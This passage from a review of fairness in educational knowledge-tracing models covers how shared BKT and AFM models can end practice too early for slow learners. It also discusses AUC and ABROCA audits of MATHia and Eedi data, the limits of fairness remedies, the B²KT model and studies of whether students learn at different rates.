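Much of the difference between the rules may come down to how much practice they require. Pelánek and Řihák (2018), in *Analysis and design of mastery learning criteria*, concluded from simulated and real data that the threshold and the choice of data matter more than the learner model. In the second experiment, the AFM rule required an estimated accuracy of 95%, while the BKT rule required a 95% probability that the student had reached a level of 55% to 59% accuracy. Doroudi and Brunskill give no practice counts for that experiment, but the formula indicates how much practice different levels of accuracy take. A slow learner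 of average ability passes 49% accuracy at the 40th question and 95% at the 99th. A fast learner reaches 60% at the 25th question and 95% at the 50th.

High accuracy also compresses differences, since nobody can exceed 100%. Measuring the gap in log-odds, the scale on which AFM's learners improve steadily, allows for this. The gap is then roughly 0.44 for every BKT and consecutive-correct rule in the second experiment, and 0.18 for AFM. So AFM does seem to reduce the gap by more than its stricter standard would explain, at least when it is the right model. A fairer comparison of the gaps would set each rule's threshold so that all the rules used the same average amount of practice.

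### From one skill to a whole course

The size of the gaps depends on the numbers used in the simulation. The learning rates in the first experiment differ by a factor of six, and a single model would make smaller errors if they differed less. Each BKT model also came from one sample of 200 students. Testing it on thousands of new learners measures precisely how that model behaves, but another 200 students would have produced somewhat different parameters. Holstein and Doroudi add that a model with the wrong form may not always hurt low performers, and that researchers should check each case.

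Doroudi and Brunskill concede that a gap of about 5% may seem small, but they point out that the simulation covers one skill, while a course has many, and later skills build on earlier ones. If the chance of missing each skill stayed the same and the skills were independent, 68% of slow learners would miss at least one of 20 skills under the mixed model, compared with 6% of fast learners. With the true models, 46% of slow learners and 33% of fast learners would. The results could be worse if the skills depend on each other, because a student who lacks one may learn the next more slowly.

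There is some evidence of such a link among Rori's users, who get ten questions per lesson whether or not they have mastered the skill. Zhang and colleagues found that students who finished a lesson with an estimate of at least 0.98 got 83% of the next lesson's questions right, against 69% for those between 0.95 and 0.98. Most of that gap reflects differences in the students and problems, but 4 percentage points remained after adjusting for these. The study was observational, so it cannot show that further practice caused the improvement, but it raises the possibility that some of the "extra" practice in the simulations would have been useful.

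Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues give more direct evidence about stricter thresholds in *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* (2025). Their randomized experiment in ALEKS, an adaptive program used mainly for mathematics and chemistry, compared a rule requiring 5 points with one requiring 3. A correct answer earns one point, or two if it follows another correct answer. Students forgot less under the stricter rule, but its advantage shrank over time. The 2019 simulations do not model forgetting, so they measure inequality only at the moment practice stops.

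Doroudi and Brunskill proposed extending the work to students who learn several skills in sequence. A measure of equity would then have to account for both how many skills each student gets through and how thoroughly the student learns them. They also wanted to test stopping rules under more theories of how students learn, then try the promising rules on real students and correct the simulations where the results disagreed.

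## 2022 to 2026: evidence from student data and the difference between fair predictions and fair teaching

The simulations showed that a shared model can end practice too early for slow learners, but not whether real tutoring software does so. Researchers have mostly checked how well a model predicts the next answer for students from different groups, which they can measure from real records.

### What AUC and ABROCA measure

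A knowledge tracing model estimates the probability that each upcoming answer will be correct. To turn these probabilities into yes-or-no predictions, a researcher picks a cutoff and predicts a correct answer whenever the probability is above it. Lowering the cutoff identifies more of the correct answers but also mislabels more of the wrong ones as correct. An ROC curve plots the share of correct answers identified against the share of wrong answers mislabeled, for every possible cutoff. AUC, which Beck and Chang used to compare their models, is the area under this curve.

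The simplest way to compare two groups is to subtract one group's AUC from the other's, but the differences can cancel out if their ROC curves cross. ABROCA avoids this by measuring the total area between the curves, so it is zero only if they are identical. Since an area can't be negative, chance alone pushes ABROCA above zero, especially in small samples.

AUC and ABROCA depend only on how the model ranks answers within each group. If a tutor added 0.05 to every estimate for one group, neither measure would change. But that group's practice would end sooner, because a mastery rule compares the estimate with a fixed threshold.

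### Equal AUC, unequal teaching

Tschiatschek and colleagues demonstrated the problem using simulated students. They call a tutoring system equitable if it teaches every student all the skills in the shortest time possible for that student. Doroudi and Brunskill had compared groups with each other and treated wasted time as secondary. The newer definition includes time and compares each student's result with the best a tutor could achieve for that student.

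No real tutor could meet this standard, because it would have to know from the start how each student learns. If students can guess, a tutor also could never be completely certain that they had learned everything. The definition is still useful for comparing two tutors that teach the same number of skills, since the more equitable one takes no longer than the other with any student.

Tschiatschek and colleagues' experiment had two groups of 200 students learning 20 skills. Group 1 had a learning rate of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.4, and group 2 had 0.3 and 0.2. Slip was 0.1 for both. They compared each group's true model with a single shared model, chosen because its AUC was nearly equal for the two groups. Practice stopped at a mastery threshold of 0.95.

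| Model | Group | AUC | Skills learned | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 1 | 0.739 | 96.1% | 308 |
| True model | 2 | 0.671 | 96.4% | 105 |
| Shared model | 1 | 0.672 | 28.7% | 61 |
| Shared model | 2 | 0.673 | 74.7% | 64 |

The true models look unfair and the shared model looks fair when judged by AUC, but the true models taught both groups almost equally well. For group 2, the shared model matched the true model's AUC but taught far fewer skills.

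The shared model has an initial knowledge of zero, a learning rate of 0.65, a guess probability of 0.1 and a slip probability of 0.4. With these values, the estimate after the first answer is 0.65, whether that answer is right or wrong. If the next answer is correct, the estimate rises to 0.97 and practice ends. A student who gets the first six questions wrong also passes, with an estimate of 0.956, because the high learning rate outweighs the mistakes.

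Nobody would deliberately run a tutor this way, so the experiment shows only that teaching can be very unequal even when AUC is equal, not how often this happens. But a slip probability of 0.4 is plausible, since Doroudi and Brunskill got slightly higher values when they fit BKT to gradual learners.

### Audits of real predictions

In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors*, Zambrano, Zhang and Baker (2024) examined BKT's predictions for 5,856 students in 12 middle and high schools in one northeastern US district. The students used MATHia, a mathematics tutor that relies on BKT, in the 2021–2022 school year. Tested on students left out of the fitting, BKT had an overall AUC of 0.782. The AUC was 0.783 for economically disadvantaged students and 0.779 for the others. It was 0.790 for English learners and 0.780 for the rest.

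The largest gap between racial and ethnic groups was 0.017, between Asian students and the 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students. Among combinations of two characteristics, such as ethnicity and special needs, the largest gap was 0.033. Zambrano and colleagues concluded that such models can be used fairly for diverse students. That may be too optimistic for other software, because MATHia's developers have used BKT for over two decades and have rewritten questions whose answers it predicted badly.

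In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did find differences in deep knowledge tracing, which replaces BKT's four parameters with a neural network. They trained four models on 15.9 million answers from 118,971 students on Eedi, a platform for multiple-choice mathematics questions. All four predicted less accurately for students eligible for free school meals or related support. ABROCA was 0.018 for three of the models and 0.023 for AKT, the most accurate. Shuffling the group labels 200 times never produced a gap as large.

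AKT also estimates the difficulty of each question. When Dang and colleagues removed that feature, its AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.766 and its ABROCA fell to 0.018. Including the feature raised overall AUC by about 0.04 and widened the gap in AUC between the groups by only 0.005, so predictions for disadvantaged students almost certainly improved too, though by less than for other students. Dang and colleagues nevertheless describe the gain in accuracy as coming partly to the detriment of disadvantaged students.

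Some skills show larger differences than the averages suggest. Across 195 skills, AKT's median ABROCA was 0.029, compared with 0.018 expected by chance, and the worst skill reached 0.122. Dang and colleagues report that Stinar and colleagues found a similar pattern for BKT in 2025, with small overall differences between students of different reading ability but large ones on particular skills.

The results also depended on the data. In OULAD, a dataset from the Open University in Britain, the models predicted less accurately for women but showed no significant gap by area deprivation. These gaps changed with the score that counted as a correct answer. The gender gap was significant at a cutoff of 70 out of 100 but not at 60, and both the gender and deprivation gaps were significant at 40. OULAD is also a poor stand-in for repeated practice on one skill because it records course assessments,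 with only seven or eight per student in the test data.

Dang and colleagues tried two standard remedies. Reweighting changes how much each answer counts in training, so that right and wrong answers carry balanced weight in each group. Adversarial training adds a second network that predicts a student's group from the main model's internal state, and trains the main model to prevent this. Neither changed ABROCA by more than 0.0015, except in one case where adversarial training ruined the model's accuracy.

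Neither audit tests the 2019 claim directly. Both compare demographic groups, whereas the simulations compared slow learners with fast ones. If every demographic group contained the same share of slow learners, a shared model could end practice too early for slow learners in every group without producing a gap between the groups. Neither audit applied a stopping rule and checked what students knew afterwards. Without a study of the decisions based on the predictions, Dang and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that the gaps harm students. In the experiment by Tschiatschek and colleagues, the true models differed in AUC by 0.068, about three times the largest overall ABROCA on Eedi, yet teaching based on them worked equally well for both groups.

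### Removing a real gap from the predictions

Adversarial training is one of several remedies that remove information about a student's group from a model. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026) argue in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* that such remedies can hurt the students they are meant to protect. If one group actually knows less, a model that predicts equal average success for both groups will overestimate that group, underestimate the other, or both. A tutor that stops practice when the model's estimate reaches a threshold will then tend to stop too early for the group that is behind.

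They also derived the smallest loss of accuracy that such a change can cause. Suppose a model sees a student's record but not the student's group. Let p0 and p1 be the two groups' shares of the students, Δ the gap between their average predictions under the best possible model, and R² the share of the variation in group membership that the records explain. Removing the gap increases the mean squared error by at least

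p0·p1·Δ² / R².

The formula follows from the cheapest way of closing the gap. Let q be the probability, judging from a student's record, that the student belongs to the group that is ahead, whose share is p1. The cheapest correction lowers each prediction by

(Δ / R²)(q − p1).

The average square of q − p1 is p0·p1·R², so the average square of the correction is p0·p1·Δ²/R². With two equal groups, a gap of 0.1 and an R² of 0.1, the average squared correction is 0.025. The correction would raise the predicted chance of success by 0.3 for a student whose record gives q = 0.2, whichever group they belonged to. It therefore raises the estimates of students whose records look weak, who most need more practice.

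Hounzinhin and colleagues used a deep knowledge tracing network on Eedi data to measure how much predictive accuracy is lost by reducing the predicted gap between disadvantaged pupils and the others. Removing nearly all of the gap raised the mean squared error by 0.021 on average and lowered AUC by 0.077. Erasing group information from the network's internal state reduced accuracy less but left 61% of the gap, partly because the network also used the skill of the next question, and the two groups got questions on different skills.

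The uncorrected result is more relevant to the 2019 claim. Disadvantaged pupils' accuracy was 8.2 percentage points lower than other pupils', but the network predicted a gap of only 4.8 points. It therefore overestimated disadvantaged pupils by 3.4 points relative to the others, an error that AUC and ABROCA may not reveal. An error in this direction would stop their practice too early. The error may shrink as the software collects more answers. In one test on pupils with long records, the predicted gap grew from 6.3 points with 25 earlier answers to 8.7 with 50, while the true gap was 10.0.

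No real tutor used these predictions, so the early stopping remains an inference. In a simulated tutor that decided how much help to give, the effect of removing the gap depended on the tutor's goal. When the goal was to raise average knowledge and every version gave the same total help, removing the gap did not harm students. Hounzinhin and colleagues recommend keeping the predictions accurate for each group and building fairness into the decisions, for example by requiring that no group's average knowledge fall.

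### Estimating a student's speed during practice

A tutor can also try to work out how fast each student learns. Tschiatschek and colleagues proposed a model for this called B²KT, or Bayesian-Bayesian knowledge tracing. It starts with several candidate sets of BKT parameters and a prior probability for each. After every answer, it gives more weight to the candidates that better predicted that student's answers so far, on all skills. The estimate that the student knows a skill is the weighted average of the candidates' estimates:

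P(knows skill | answers) = Σ P(knows skill | answers, candidate) × P(candidate | answers).

In the main experiment, the candidates were the slow and fast learners from 2019, with learning rates of 0.05 and 0.3 and equal prior weights. A single answer is weak evidence of which kind of student is practicing. A correct answer to the second question has a probability of 0.23 for a slow learner and 0.38 for a fast one, so it raises the weight on "fast" only from 0.50 to 0.62.

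With a single skill, B²KT therefore did about as well as the mixed BKT model. With 20 skills, the difference was clear:

| Model | Slow, skills learned | Fast, skills learned | Slow, questions | Fast, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed BKT | 94.5% | 99.7% | 467 | 170 |
| B²KT | 96.7% | 96.7% | 493 | 120 |

B²KT closed the equity gap with less practice overall. Slow learners answered about one more question per skill, while fast learners answered 50 fewer in total and learned slightly fewer skills.

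The test favored B²KT because the candidates included both groups' exact parameters. Tschiatschek and colleagues also tried students whose learning rate, 0.18, was not among the candidates. These students learned 98.8% of the material when there was one skill but 94.2% when there were 20, compared with 97.8% under their true model. As the answers accumulated, B²KT probably settled on the "fast" candidate and began ending their practice too soon. More candidates would help but would require more computation. B²KT also assumes that a student who learns one skill slowly will learn the others slowly too.

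### Whether students learn at different speeds

Koedinger, Carvalho, Liu and McLaughlin (2023) cast doubt on the idea of slow and fast learners in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*. They studied 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 students in 27 datasets, using a version of AFM that gives each student a separate learning rate. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* that, in this study, a student at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needed about 13 practice opportunities to reach 80% accuracy, while one at the 75th percentile needed about 4. Students at the 25th and 75th percentiles of learning rate needed about 8 and 7 opportunities, respectively.

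The typical learning rate was 0.09 log-odds per opportunity, and the middle half of students fell between roughly 0.08 and 0.10, a range of only 0.018. In the 2019 AFM experiment, fast learners learned twice as quickly as slow ones. The new finding is closer to the result from the 1992 Lisp class, whose two halves differed more in initial knowledge than in learning rate.

Others have found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, report robust support for it in a large and diverse sample, which Lee and colleagues put at over 15,000 MATHia students. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026) covers 7,161 students, the middle half of whom spanned 15.3 percentage points in initial knowledge but only 0.26 points in learning rate. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of general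 chemistry, found nearly parallel learning curves for students who started at very different levels.

But all these results depend on how the model measures learning. Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, objects that the model measures learning only from the start of practice. A student who learns a lot from the lesson beforehand starts practice at a higher level, and the model counts this as initial knowledge rather than fast learning.

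Lee and colleagues found that differences in the length of practice records can skew the model's results. Fast learners reach the mastery threshold sooner, so their records are shorter. The model fits a straight line in log-odds to each record, but learning often slows with practice. When it does, a line fitted to the first few answers is steeper than one fitted to a hundred. A few long records can also dominate the results. In one dataset, 16% of the records contained 80% of the answers.

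To test whether this mattered, they obtained 26 of the 27 datasets. In the 20 where the comparison was possible, they fitted the same model to only the first ten answers in each record. The estimated spread of initial knowledge barely changed, but the standard deviation of learning rates rose by a median of 118%. In nine datasets, they also fitted the model to short and long records separately, and the spread of learning rates was larger among the short records in all nine.

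As a rough illustration, doubling the typical standard deviation of 0.025 and using the new median learning rate of 0.126 would put the middle half of students between about 0.09 and 0.16, nearly the twofold difference in the 2019 AFM experiment. Lee and colleagues claim only that the estimated spread depends heavily on which answers go into the model, not that they have found the true spread. The evidence that students learn at similar rates is therefore too uncertain to refute the 2019 scenario, but a sixfold difference, as in the BKT experiment, still looks extreme.

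Even if everybody learned at the same rate, a shared BKT model could still treat some students unfairly. Suppose a tutor assumes that 40% of students already know a skill, with a learning rate of 0.1, a guess probability of 0.2 and a slip probability of 0.1. After three correct answers, it estimates a 0.99 probability that the student knows the skill and ends practice. For a student from a group in which only 5% already knew the skill, the correct estimate would be 0.91. This error fades with further answers because the model uses the initial estimate only once, unlike the learning rate, which it applies after every answer.

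### A tutor that chooses how to help

Brunskill later worked on a tutor that adapts the help it gives, described in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2023). The tutor used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from experience which actions lead to the best results, to choose what support to give students who were learning about volume through a story. In two studies with different groups of students, those with the lowest scores on the initial test benefited most.

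This is encouraging evidence from real students, but it covers one mathematical topic, and students who start with low scores have the most room to improve. A low initial score also measures prior knowledge, not learning speed. The tutor chose what support to give, whereas the systems in the 2019 simulations decided when practice should stop.
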